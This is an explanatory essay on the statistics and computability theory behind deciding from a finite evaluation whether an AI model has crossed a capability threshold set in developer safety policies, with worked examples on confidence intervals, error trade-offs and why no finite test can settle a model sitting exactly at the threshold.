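# Deciding from a finite evaluation whether an AI model has crossed a capability threshold

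## What it means to decide that a model has crossed a threshold

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which an AI developer's policy, or a law, calls for a specified response. These abilities include guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, automating attacks on critical computer systems, and doing the work of AI researchers. Developers define their thresholds in advance and then test new models to see which have crossed them. Because any test has a finite number of tasks and attempts at each, the decision is an inference from limited data, and the data may not be enough to decide whether a model close to the threshold has crossed it.

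### The policy and its trigger

Most of these policies rest on a conditional promise. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the general form, in which a developer whose model has capability X must delay deployment or further development until risk mitigations Y are in place. Its example is a model that could advise a malicious actor well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may offer such a model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice out of it, and may store the model's weights (the trained numbers that make up the model) only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. Part of the appeal is political, because people who expect the capability soon and people who expect it never can both agree to the commitment.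 The doubters expect that it will require little more of them than testing.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, surveyed twelve developer policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine of them. OpenAI has two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Signatories of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also commit to defining measurable risk tiers based on model capabilities, and California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds.

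The "then" part of an if-then commitment can be weaker than the formula suggests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has a table of thresholds and the company's plans for each. One threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential. For that threshold, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, plans to maintain or improve its existing protections, including automated filters against misuse, access controls and security measures. The table also lists what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do at each threshold, but the company states that it cannot commit to those measures unilaterally. Its earlier policy had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did.

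Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold is difficult partly because policies describe thresholds mostly in words, while tests return numbers. The Carnegie Endowment's primer describes an experiment that would test for one such threshold directly. Researchers would give determined, reasonably talented people with no deep expertise basic equipment and the model, then see whether they managed to produce and release a particular weapon "a reasonably high percentage of the time", and more often than a control group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment because it could release a real weapon, and even if somebody could, "reasonably high" would still need a figure. Developers instead use laboratory work with a harmless stand-in or, far more often, quick question sets that are strictly easier than the real task. A model that does badly on an easier test probably lacks the dangerous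 ability, but doing well doesn't establish that a model has it.

Developers differ in how far they commit to numerical thresholds. Microsoft keeps its thresholds qualitative to stay flexible, according to METR, while xAI relies on quantitative ones. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Some thresholds are also hard to assess by counting completed tasks. For example, one of Anthropic's tests for automated research is whether the overall pace of AI progress has doubled for reasons that plausibly include AI's own contribution. Where a task-based test does fit, someone has to choose a kind of task and a threshold value, *t*, before the policy can be applied to data.

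### Score, success rate and danger

Evaluation reports often run together three things that need separate names.

The **score** is the share of tasks that the model completed in the runs the developer made. If it completed 52 of 100, the score is 0.52. The score is known exactly if the grading is right.

The **success rate**, *p*, is the long-run share of tasks of a given kind that the model would complete. It can't be observed directly, so it has to be estimated. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an evaluation as random draws from a much larger, unseen pool, so the average score on those questions is an estimate of the average over the pool. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, similarly distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions,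 and warns that common ways of reporting results may conflate the two. An estimate for the wider universe has wider error bars because it must allow for chance in which questions were drawn. NIST found that two models can differ significantly on the fixed set without differing significantly across the wider universe. For a capability threshold, accuracy across the wider universe is what matters, because a malicious user won't keep to the tasks the developer chose.

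The success rate is meant to indicate **danger**, but a high rate can be weak evidence of it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, counts a skill as dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on some credible path to harm. It describes a study in which people without expertise who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus compared with those who used the internet alone. Yet a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on completing a multistage procedure. These were separate studies, so the contrast is only suggestive. Still, a model could plausibly have a high and accurately measured success rate at writing protocols without making the hard part of the work easier.

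Statisticians can estimate a model's underlying success rate from its score on a finite set of tasks. Whether that rate indicates danger depends on how well the tasks represent the harm, which biologists and security specialists are better placed to judge.

### Model A and Model B

Suppose a developer has a large pool of tasks and regards the threshold as crossed when a model's success rate is above *t*, set here at 0.5 for convenience. It draws 100 tasks at random from the pool and gives each of two models one run at each task. Model A completes 70 and Model B completes 52.

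Because the tasks are drawn at random and each is run once, each result is an independent success or failure with probability *p*, whatever the mix of easy and hard tasks in the pool. If the developer ran each task ten times, it would have 1,000 results but not 1,000 independent draws from the pool, and Miller warns against computing the error as though it did.

If the developer had drawn a different 100 tasks, both scores would probably have been slightly different. Scores can also vary because a language model may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. The resulting chance difference between the score and the success rate is called sampling error. Its typical size, the standard error, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for a success rate *p* and *n* tasks. For a success rate of 0.5 and 100 tasks, it is 0.05, or five tasks.

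A confidence interval gives a range of success rates compatible with a score. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) explain in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the "95 percent" describes the procedure, meaning that over many repetitions, 95 percent of the intervals computed this way will contain the true success rate. People commonly read it as a 95 percent chance that the true rate lies inside the one interval they have, but that is a different claim and requires a Bayesian calculation.

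There are several recipes for the interval. The familiar one takes the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error worked out from the score itself. Bowyer and colleagues tried it on simulated evaluations whose true success rates they knew. With 100 tasks, the supposed 95 percent intervals contained the truth only 92.5 percent of the time. The recipe also breaks down at the extremes: if a model fails every task, the interval shrinks to zero width, as though the developer had learned that the model can never succeed. The Wilson interval performed well in the same simulations. It collects every value of *p* that satisfies

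|score − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

so that the standard error comes from the candidate success rate instead of the score. For the two models it gives:

| | Tasks completed | Score | 95 percent Wilson interval | Is 0.5 inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 of 100 | 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.78 | No |
| Model B | 52 of 100 | 0.52 | 0.42 to 0.62 | Yes |

Readers can check the last column by hand. At *p* = 0.5, the right-hand side of the inequality is 1.96 × 0.05, or 0.098. Model A's score is 0.20 away from the threshold value, about twice that, and Model B's is 0.02 away. A model whose success rate was exactly 0.5 would complete 70 or more tasks in roughly one evaluation out of 25,000, and 52 or more in about 38 out of 100.

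We can conclude that Model A's success rate is above 0.5, unless the sample was a very unlikely one. We can't yet conclude this about Model B. Its score is above the threshold, but a true success rate of 0.45 could easily have produced that score, and so could one of 0.60. It is accurate to write that the evaluation did not show that Model B had crossed the threshold, but a hurried reader will take this to mean that the evaluation showed Model B had not crossed it, which the data do not support.

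The developer could ignore the interval and declare the threshold crossed whenever the score exceeds 0.5. This rule can lead to a false alarm, where the developer declares the threshold crossed when it is not, or a miss, where the developer declares it not crossed when it is. With 100 tasks, a model whose success rate is 0.45 would set off a false alarm in about 13 percent of evaluations, and a model at 0.55 would produce a miss in about 18 percent. Lowering the cut-off reduces misses but increases false alarms. The two errors also affect different people, since needless safeguards burden the developer and its customers, while a miss exposes everybody else to a dangerous model without safeguards.

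For a given number of tasks and a given cut-off, how often these errors occur depends on the margin, which is the distance between the success rate and the threshold value. The margin is a property of the model and the pool of tasks, and the developer can only estimate it. For Model B, the 0.02 between its score and the threshold value is a poor estimate. A known margin is a guarantee, given before any testing, that the success rate lies at least some stated distance from the threshold value, on either side. The developer has no such guarantee for either model, though it turned out not to need one for Model A.

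### A shortage of data, or something worse?

Real developers face cases like Model B. When Anthropic (2026) explained its policy rewrite in February, it reported that some models had clearly approached its thresholds but that it was still substantially uncertain whether they had passed them.

Running more tasks can settle the matter if the model's true success rate differs from the threshold. If Model B attempted 10,000 tasks and completed 5,200, its score would still be 0.52, but the Wilson interval would run from 0.51 to 0.53, above the threshold of 0.5. However, a model whose success rate is exactly 0.5 might also complete 52 out of 100 tasks. For that model, a larger sample would narrow the interval around 0.5, and the interval would lie entirely above 0.5 only by chance, giving a false alarm. After 100 tasks, the developer cannot tell which case it faces. Mathematics has a similar-looking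 problem. No program can decide, for every pair of computable numbers (numbers that a program can approximate to any precision asked for), whether the two are equal, though comparing them is routine when there is a known gap between them.

So is Model B's case a shortage of data, or is it something that no finite test can cure? There are four main views.

- The mathematical result carries over, because testing can only ever narrow the range in which the success rate lies, and no finite amount of narrowing is sure to settle a model that may sit exactly on the threshold value.
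- The result does not carry over, because an evaluation draws random samples and tolerates a stated rate of error, whereas the theorem is about programs that must always be right.
- Sampling error is the lesser worry, because the main uncertainty lies in elicitation (the effort spent on getting a model to show its full ability) and in whether the tasks represent the danger, and more samples reduce neither.
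- The developer does not need to know which side Model B is on, because it can choose a sensible response, such as applying the safeguards some way below the threshold, while the question stays open.

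## What is proved about comparing computable numbers

Checking whether a model's success rate is above a threshold means comparing two real numbers, one of which the developer can only approximate. Since 1912, mathematicians have studied an idealised version of this task in which every approximation comes with a guaranteed limit on its error. Even with that guarantee, no program can compare every pair of numbers exactly, but a program can compare any pair to within a small tolerance.

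### Numbers that a program can approximate

A real number *a* is computable if some program, given any whole number *n*, outputs a fraction *a*(*n*) that lies within 2⁻ⁿ of *a*:

|*a*(*n*) − *a*| < 2⁻ⁿ

Increasing *n* by 1 halves the permitted error, which is about a thousandth at *n* = 10 and a millionth at *n* = 20. All fractions are computable, and so are π, *e* and √2.

*Delta-Decidability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) uses this form of the definition. *Computability and analysis* (Avigad and Brattka, 2012) traces the idea to the French mathematician Émile Borel, who in 1912 asked for approximations within 1/*n*. Alan Turing's 1936 paper instead required a machine that prints the number's digits, which he corrected a year later because digits can be impossible to determine from approximations. Suppose a program's approximations begin 1/2, 1/2, 1/2. The first binary digit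 must be 1 if the number is above 1/2 and 0 if it is below, but later approximations could still move to either side of 1/2. Finding that digit amounts to a threshold test at 0.5, and no program can do this for every sequence of approximations.

The definition depends on the error limit, which always holds, whereas a confidence interval can miss the true value. If a program can approach a number only from below, with no limit on the remaining error, the number may not be computable.

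### Refining until the numbers separate

To find out whether *a* is less than *b*, we can compute both numbers to higher and higher precision. At step *n*, we know that *a* lies between *a*(*n*) − 2⁻ⁿ and *a*(*n*) + 2⁻ⁿ, and we have a similar interval for *b*. We stop and answer "yes" as soon as the whole of the first interval lies below the second:

*a*(*n*) + 2⁻ⁿ ≤ *b*(*n*) − 2⁻ⁿ

This answer cannot be wrong, because *a* is below the left-hand side and *b* is above the right-hand side.

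If *a* is less than *b*, the procedure is also certain to stop. Each approximation is off by less than 2⁻ⁿ, so *b*(*n*) − *a*(*n*) is greater than *d* − 2 × 2⁻ⁿ, where *d* = *b* − *a*. The intervals separate once *b*(*n*) − *a*(*n*) reaches 2 × 2⁻ⁿ, which happens by the time 2⁻ⁿ is at most *d*/4.

Take π and the schoolbook fraction 22/7, and let the program round each to the nearest multiple of 2⁻ⁿ:

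| *n* | Error limit | Approximation to π | Approximation to 22/7 | Intervals separate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0625 | 3.1250 | 3.1250 | No |
| 8 | 0.0039 | 3.1406 | 3.1445 | No |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 3.1416 | 3.1426 | No |
| 11 | 0.00049 | 3.1416 | 3.1431 | Yes |

At *n* = 11 we know that π is below 3.1421 and 22/7 is above 3.1425, so π is smaller. The true difference is about 0.00126, and a quarter of that is 0.00032. The rule therefore guaranteed separation by *n* = 12, and the rounding happened to produce it one step earlier.

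If *a* is greater than *b*, a second check with the roles reversed will detect this. But if the two are equal, their intervals overlap at every step and the procedure runs forever, as it would if we gave it two different formulas for π. After a million steps, we would know that the two values were extremely close, which would also be true if they differed in some later digit.

A yes-or-no question is decidable if some procedure always stops with the right answer. It is semi-decidable if some procedure stops whenever the answer is yes but may run forever when the answer is no. For computable numbers *a* and *b*, "*a* is less than *b*" and "*a* differs from *b*" are both semi-decidable. For this reason, *Rigorous Function Calculi in Ariadne* (2023), which describes software for numerical work with guaranteed error bounds, treats "undetermined" as a valid result of a comparison rather than an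 error.

### Why no program can test equality

Rice (1954) proved in *Recursive real numbers* that no program can decide, for every pair of computable numbers, whether the two are equal. For some pairs, perhaps including the two formulas for π, a different program could avoid the endless run by inspecting the formulas and working out that they agree.

The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to decide from a program's text whether the program will ever stop. No program can solve it in general. If some program H could, we could write a program D that takes the text of any program P and uses H to find out whether P stops when given its own text. D then loops forever if P stops, and stops if P does not. When given its own text, D would therefore stop exactly if it does not stop, which is impossible, so H cannot exist.

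To connect this with numbers, take any program M and define a number *x* as follows:

- *x* = 2⁻ᵏ if M halts at step *k*
- *x* = 0 if M never halts

We can compute *x* to any precision without knowing whether M halts. To find *x*(*n*), we run M for *n* steps. If it halts at some step *k* by then, we output 2⁻ᵏ, which is exactly *x*. If it is still running, we output 0. In that case *x* is either 0 or some 2⁻ᵏ with *k* greater than *n*, so the error is at most half of 2⁻ⁿ. Both outputs meet the definition, so *x* is a computable number.

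Suppose a program could correctly decide whether any two computable numbers are equal. Given *x* and 0, it would output "equal" if M never halts and "different" if M halts. Since M could be any program, this would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. So no such equality test exists. *Degree-Theoretic Aspects of Computably Enumerable Reals* (Calude, Coles and colleagues, 1998) credits Ernst Specker with first coding the halting problem into a sequence of fractions in this way.

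No program can report the sign of every computable number. Given the same number *x*, such a program would report positive if M halts and zero if it doesn't, which would solve the halting problem. No program can decide for every computable number whether it is above 0.5 either, because 0.5 + *x* is above 0.5 if M halts and exactly 0.5 if it doesn't. The argument works for any other computable threshold.

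The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics* gives a more concrete example, based on whether the decimal digits of π contain a run of 100 zeros, which was an open question at the time of writing. The entry defines a number that is zero if there is no such run, negative if the first one ends at an odd-numbered digit, and positive if it ends at an even-numbered digit. Anyone can compute this number to a thousand places by computing enough digits of π. If no run appears in those digits, all thousand places are zeros and the number's sign remains unknown.

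### What a promise of difference buys, and what a known gap adds

The theory contains two guarantees of different strength, but people often summarise both by saying that two numbers are comparable once there is a gap between them.

The weaker one is a promise only that *a* and *b* are different. Rice also proved that this is enough to make the comparison decidable. We run the checks for "*a* is less than *b*" and "*a* is greater than *b*" side by side, and one of them must eventually stop. We already knew that π and 22/7 are different, because π is irrational and 22/7 is not. But we could not have predicted from this alone that the answer would come at *n* = 11.

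No fixed precision is enough to tell apart every pair of different numbers, because the difference can be arbitrarily small. If the program M in the halting argument stops at step 1,000,000, then *x* is 2 to the power of minus 1,000,000, and the comparison with 0 stops only at *n* = 1,000,001. Avigad and Brattka quote Borel's 1912 remark that one can tell that two numbers are unequal with enough precision, but that in general one doesn't know in advance how much is enough.

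Some mathematicians doubt that a search of this kind should count as a method. It relies on Markov's principle, the assumption that if it is impossible for every term in a sequence of zeros and ones to be zero, a search through the terms will find a one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics* remarks that the principle doesn't guarantee finding it before the end of the universe, and that most practitioners of constructive mathematics, who accept only proofs that supply a method, regard the principle with at least suspicion.

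A guarantee that *a* and *b* are at least *g* apart is stronger than a guarantee only that they differ. It lets us choose *n* before computing anything, instead of searching for an unknown number of steps. We take the first *n* for which 2⁻ⁿ is no more than *g*/4. For example, if π and 22/7 are guaranteed to differ by at least 0.001, we need an error limit of 0.00025 or less, so *n* = 12 is enough.

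A guarantee that the numbers are at least *g* apart also allows a shortcut. Once 2⁻ⁿ is no more than *g*/2, *a*(*n*) and *b*(*n*) must be in the same order as *a* and *b*, so we can compare the approximations directly, even if the intervals still overlap. But if the numbers are in fact closer than *g*, the shortcut still returns an answer, which may be wrong, and the output doesn't show whether it is. Waiting for the intervals to separate is safer. If the guarantee is false, the budget may run out before we get an answer, but any answer we do get is correct.

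Sometimes the form of two numbers guarantees a minimum gap between them if they differ. Two different fractions with denominators of at most 100, for example, must be at least 1/10,000 apart. If we know that *a* and *b* are such fractions, we can test whether they are equal, because overlapping intervals prove equality once 2⁻ⁿ is below 1/40,000. Borel also noticed that "known conditions" on how two numbers are defined can give a lower limit on their difference. However, *Rigorous Function Calculi in Ariadne* reports that nobody knew whether equality was decidable for numbers built with exponential and trigonometric functions.

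### A comparison that always stops

If we have no guarantee about the gap, we can change the question instead. Choose a tolerance *e*, as small as you like but greater than zero, and ask for one of two answers:

- *a* is below *b* + *e*
- *a* is above *b* − *e*

At least one of these is always true. If *a* and *b* are less than *e* apart, both are true, and we accept either.

The procedure chooses *n* large enough that 2⁻ⁿ is at most *e*/2, then computes *a*(*n*) and *b*(*n*) once. If *a*(*n*) is no greater than *b*(*n*), it returns "*a* is below *b* + *e*". This is true because *a* is less than *e*/2 above *a*(*n*), and *b* is less than *e*/2 below *b*(*n*). Otherwise, it returns "*a* is above *b* − *e*", which is true for the same reason. With a tolerance of 0.01, the comparison of π and 22/7 stops at *n* = 8 and returns "π is below 22/7 + 0.01". An exact comparison of two formulas for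 π would run forever, but with the same tolerance the procedure returns a true answer at *n* = 8.

We can put all of the tolerance on one side. A procedure can always return either "*a* is less than *b*", with no tolerance, or "*b* exceeds *a* by less than *e*, if at all". It computes both numbers until 2⁻ⁿ is no more than *e*/4, then gives the first answer if the intervals have separated with *a* below *b*, and the second otherwise. Gao and colleagues proved a much more general result, which covers logical statements about computable functions whose variables stay within fixed bounds. Their algorithm reports either that the statement is true or that a slightly more demanding version of it is false. This can be used to check engineered systems. If the statement is that a system is safe, the answer "true" proves it, while the other answer means that a small disturbance, of a size the user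 has chosen, would make the system unsafe.

Gao and colleagues call the region where both answers are correct the "grey area" and show that no program can tell in general whether a statement lies in it. For example, checking whether two numbers are less than *e* apart requires comparing their distance with *e* exactly, which no program can do in general either.

In constructive mathematics, the comparison with tolerance replaces the usual rule that any number is below, equal to or above any other. If *a* is less than *b*, then any number *x* is above *a* or below *b*. This follows from comparing *x* with the midpoint of *a* and *b*, using half the distance between them as the tolerance. For example, every number is above 0.45 or below 0.55, and we can always find at least one of these that is true, although we can't always find out whether the number is above 0.5. nLab's *comparison* gives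 this as a property of "less than" on the real numbers that holds even though we cannot prove constructively that any two numbers are in order one way or the other. Kingdon (2020) gives a computer-checked proof in *Theorem axpre-ltwlin*.

### Halting and missing information

Two different obstacles stand in the way of an exact comparison, and the halting proof brings out only one of them.

That proof assumes that we have the texts of the programs that generate the numbers. Equality is still undecidable because no program can determine from the text of an arbitrary program whether it will ever halt. If a device could correctly answer every question about halting, we could ask it whether the search that refines *a* and *b* until they separate ever stops. If the search never stops, the numbers are equal. The device would therefore make equality decidable for numbers given as program texts.

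But suppose that we receive only the approximations, one after another, from a source that nobody can inspect. If all the approximations up to the *n*th are 0, they are equally consistent with the number 0 and with the number 2⁻ⁿ/2. Any answer we give at this point would be wrong for one of them. Reading further only moves the problem to a smaller scale, and the imaginary device cannot help, because there is no program text to give it. The obstacle is a lack of information, so unlimited computing power would not overcome it.

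Escardó (2000), in *Introduction to exact numerical computation*, makes the distinction more technically, attributing the failure of such case-by-case definitions to "topological rather than recursion-theoretic reasons". Topology, the study of nearness and continuity, is relevant because a program computing any function of a real number has only incomplete information about that number. To output *f*(*x*) to within some error, a program that computes a function *f* must stop after reading finitely many approximations to *x*. The same approximations would also be acceptable for any number *y* close enough to *x*. Given them as approximations to *y*, the program would produce the same output, so *f*(*y*) must be close to *f*(*x*). A computable function on the real numbers is therefore continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the input can't make the output jump.

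A yes/no test with a threshold of 0.5 has to output 0 for every number up to 0.5 and 1 for every number above it. Its output jumps at the threshold, so the test is not computable. This argument does not rely on the halting problem. *Decision problems for linear recurrences involving arbitrary real numbers* (2020) states more generally that the only sets of real numbers whose membership a program can decide are the empty set and the set of all real numbers. Any other set has a boundary where the answer has to jump.

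Semi-decidable questions avoid this problem because a program has to answer only when the answer is yes. A program that confirms a number is above 0.5 does so from finitely many approximations, so it would also confirm this for all sufficiently close numbers. Those confirmations would be correct, since all numbers close enough to a number above 0.5 are also above 0.5. The same reasoning rules out a program that confirms "exactly 0.5" or "at most 0.5", because 0.5 qualifies but numbers slightly above it don't, however close they are. *The physical Church-Turing thesis and non deterministic computation over the real numbers* (2023) proves the general result that for each member of a semi-decidable set, all sufficiently close numbers are also in the set.

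Computable functions must be continuous, but many can still be defined by cases. *On the Complexity of Real Functions* explains that a function made of two computable pieces is itself computable if the pieces agree where they meet. For example, the smaller of *x* and *y* is defined as "*x* if *x* is at most *y*, and otherwise *y*". The two values are equal where the definition switches, so we can compute the smaller one to any precision even when we cannot tell whether *x* is at most *y*. Similarly, a function that rises steadily from 0 at 0.45 to 1 at 0.55 is computable, but one that jumps from 0 to 1 at 0.5 is not.

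The comparison with tolerance can return one of two answers without breaking the rule against jumps, because its answer depends on the approximations as well as on the numbers. Two programs for the same *a* may output slightly different fractions, one just below *b*(*n*) and the other just above it, and so lead to different answers, both true. An exact threshold test would have to give the same answer for both programs.

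Having the program text does not in general make up for the lack of information, even though a text contains more than any finite list of approximations. Avigad and Brattka describe a theorem, which Kreisel, Lacombe and Shoenfield proved and Ceitin proved independently, about programs that receive the text of another program that computes the number. Any function such a program computes on the computable numbers must still be continuous. Avigad and Brattka call this a deep result, whereas they call continuity "obvious" for programs that read only approximations.

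### One procedure for every pair

The theorem concerns a single procedure that has to work for every pair of numbers it receives. It doesn't imply that equality is undecidable for any particular pair. Two given numbers are either equal or different, so either a program that always prints "equal" or one that always prints "different" gives the right answer, though we may not know which.

Calude and colleagues consider a computable sequence of fractions that converges to a limit at a known rate, and ask which fractions appear in it. They give a correct procedure for each of three cases: the limit is irrational, it is a fraction in the sequence, or it is a fraction outside the sequence. One of these cases must apply, so every sequence has a correct procedure. But they show that no single procedure works for all sequences, because it would have to determine which case applies.

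A mathematician can prove that two formulas for π agree by using facts about those formulas that a general comparison procedure would not have. Similarly, somebody may one day settle whether π contains 100 consecutive zeros, which would also settle the sign of the number in the encyclopedia's example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses another famous open problem in a similar example and calls its role "purely dramatic", because a proof or disproof would settle only that one number, and there would still be no general procedure for comparing computable numbers.

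## The case that the result carries over to test scores

A developer evaluating a model gets results one task at a time, and nobody knows how to work out the model's success rate from its weights without running it. This is much like receiving approximations to a number from a source that nobody can inspect, which doesn't provide enough information for an exact comparison. Test results don't provide that kind of information either, even if we accept a high rate of error.

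### The chance of a verdict cannot jump

Suppose the developer draws *n* tasks at random from its pool, runs each one once, and applies a rule that turns the results into a verdict of "crossed" or "not crossed". If the model's success rate is *p*, any particular sequence of results with *k* successes has probability

*p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The chance of a "crossed" verdict is the sum of these probabilities over all the sequences that produce it. With three tasks and a majority rule, those are the three sequences with two successes and the one with three, so the chance is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. This is 0.485 for a success rate of 0.49, exactly 0.5 for 0.5, and 0.515 for 0.51.

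For any rule, the sum is a polynomial in *p*. Polynomials are continuous, so a small enough change in the success rate changes the chance of "crossed" by as little as we like. A perfect test would need that chance to be 0 for every success rate up to *t* and 1 for every rate above it, but a polynomial cannot jump from 0 to 1.

Suppose a model exactly at the threshold *t* has a 30 percent chance of the verdict "crossed". A model just below *t* has almost the same chance, and for that model the verdict is a false alarm. A model just above *t* has about a 70 percent chance of "not crossed", which is a miss. Close enough to *t*, the two error rates always add up to almost 100 percent. If a developer keeps false alarms to 5 percent for every model up to *t*, it will miss a model just above *t* about 95 percent of the time or more. Tossing a coin instead of using the results would give error rates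 of 50 percent each, which also add up to 100 percent.

With more tasks the curve gets steeper, but it still doesn't jump. Here are the chances for 100 tasks and a threshold value of 0.5, if the rule returns "crossed" for 51 or more successes:

| Success rate | Chance of "crossed" | Chance of an error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.13 (false alarm) |
| 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.38 (false alarm) |
| 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 (false alarm) |
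| 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.46 (miss) |
| 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.18 (miss) |

A cleverer rule would not help. The developer could give some tasks more weight, run a Bayesian analysis, or break ties at random, and the chance of a "crossed" verdict would still be a polynomial. This would be true even of a rule that no computer could carry out, so more computing power would not remove the obstacle.

The assumption that tasks are drawn at random also matters little. Suppose the developer instead uses a fixed set, with some tasks harder than others. *Multiparameter Bernoulli Factories* (2022) deals with the equivalent problem for several coins, each with its own unknown bias. The chance of a "crossed" verdict is then a polynomial in the tasks' separate success rates. A slight rise in all of these rates can take their average past the threshold while barely changing the chance of that verdict.

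### Two models that 100 runs can barely tell apart

Continuity guarantees that any rule will be unreliable when the true success rate is close enough to the threshold, but it doesn't establish how close. We can quantify this with Le Cam's bound, which limits how well any rule can distinguish between two possible success rates, one on each side of the threshold.

It relies on the total variation distance between the two, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same set of results. Let *R* be the set of results for which our rule returns "crossed". Write P₀(*R*) for the probability of *R* at the lower success rate and P₁(*R*) for its probability at the higher one. The false-alarm rate is P₀(*R*) and the miss rate is 1 − P₁(*R*), so

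false-alarm rate + miss rate = 1 − (P₁(*R*) − P₀(*R*))

The difference in brackets can't be greater than the total variation distance, so the two error rates add up to at least 1 minus that distance. The larger error rate is therefore at least half of this amount, and *Empirical Bayes for correlated Gaussian sequence model* (2026) uses the bound in that form. The textbook *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) proves that the sum of the error rates always reaches its minimum under the rule that returns "crossed" whenever the results are at least as probable at the higher success rate as at the lower one.

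Take a model with a success rate of 0.49 and another at 0.51, with 100 runs for each. The total variation distance is awkward to calculate directly, but we can limit it by way of another quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two success rates give to a result. For a single run it is

0.49 × ln(0.49/0.51) + 0.51 × ln(0.51/0.49) ≈ 0.0008

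The first term is for a success and the second for a failure. Divergences add up over independent runs, so 100 runs give about 0.08. Pinsker's inequality, one of the standard tools listed in *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024), bounds the total variation distance by the square root of half the divergence, which here is √0.04 = 0.2. The two error rates therefore add up to at least 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

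A developer that held false alarms to 5 percent for the model at 0.49 would therefore miss the model at 0.51 at least 75 percent of the time. The rule in the table above has error rates of 0.38 and 0.46, which add up to 0.84, slightly above the bound. No rule has a lower total for this pair, because every count of 51 or more successes is more probable at 0.51 than at 0.49, and a count of exactly 50 is equally probable at both. The 100 runs thus reduce the total error from 1, which is achievable without any runs, to 0.84.

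The same bound allows much more accurate tests when the two possibilities are far apart. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) applies it to samples from language models served over the internet, to detect whether the model behind a service has changed. In one example, the model either picks between two tokens (the chunks of text that it outputs) with equal probability or always outputs the same one. Each sample halves the chance that the first kind of model has matched the second every time. After ten samples, that chance is below one in a thousand, and Le Cam's bound puts almost no limit on a test's accuracy. Randomness alone therefore doesn't make the comparison between 0.49 and 0.51 hard.

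Running more tasks makes it easier to tell any two particular success rates apart, but for any number of runs, there are closer rates that we still can't reliably distinguish. For two success rates a distance *m* below and above 0.5, the divergence per run is about 8*m*², so Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance over *n* runs to about 2*m*√*n*. With a million runs, any rule for telling a model at 0.49995 from one at 0.50005 still has error rates that add up to at least 0.9. Reading more approximations to a number likewise only moved the difficulty to a smaller scale.

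### Running tasks until the evidence is clear

Fixing the number of runs in advance may seem unfairly restrictive, because a developer could instead keep adding tasks until the evidence is clear. That might take 50 tasks for one model and 50,000 for another. The procedure that compared π with 22/7 likewise kept increasing its precision until the intervals separated.

Such tests face the same obstacle if they are certain to stop. The proof comes from a problem about coins. We have a coin with an unknown chance *p* of landing heads, which we can toss as often as we like, and we want to use it to imitate another coin whose chance of heads is some chosen function of *p*. John von Neumann showed in 1951 how to imitate a fair coin with a biased one. We toss the biased coin twice, count heads then tails as heads and tails then heads as tails, and start again if the two tosses match. A perfect threshold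 test would similarly turn a model with success rate *p* into a coin that always lands heads if *p* is above *t* and never does otherwise.

Nacu and Peres (2005), in *Fast simulation of new coins from old*, look at such a procedure after *n* tosses and trap its final outcome between two polynomials. For a test of a model, the argument runs as follows:

1. Let *L*(*p*) be the chance that the test has already stopped within *n* runs with the verdict "crossed". Let *U*(*p*) be the chance that it has either done so or is still running. Both depend only on the first *n* results, so both are polynomials in *p*.
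2. The chance that the test eventually returns "crossed" lies between *L*(*p*) and *U*(*p*). The gap between them is the chance that the test is still running after *n* runs.
3. If the test is certain to stop when *p* = *t*, we can choose *n* large enough to make the gap at *t* smaller than 0.01.
4. Now keep that *n* fixed. Since *L* and *U* are continuous, both stay within 0.01 of their values at *t* for every success rate close enough to *t*.
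5. For all those success rates, the chance of an eventual "crossed" lies between *L*(*t*) − 0.01 and *U*(*t*) + 0.01. This range is less than 0.03 wide, and it also contains the chance at *t* itself.

The same argument holds for any other small number in place of 0.01, so the chance of a "crossed" verdict cannot jump at *t*. The false-alarm rate just below *t* and the miss rate just above it again add up to almost 1.

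For example, a developer could run tasks until either successes or failures lead by ten, then conclude "crossed" if successes lead and "not crossed" if failures do. This test is certain to stop whatever the model's success rate *p*, and it takes 100 runs on average when *p* is 0.5. The chance of concluding "crossed" is 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)¹⁰). That is about 98 percent when *p* is 0.6, but only 60 percent when *p* is 0.51, and still 40 percent when *p* is 0.49.

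Only step 3 requires the test to stop, and only at *t* itself. The argument therefore doesn't apply if a developer uses a test that may run forever for a model exactly at the threshold. The interval procedure for computable numbers avoided wrong answers in the same way, by running forever when the two numbers were equal.

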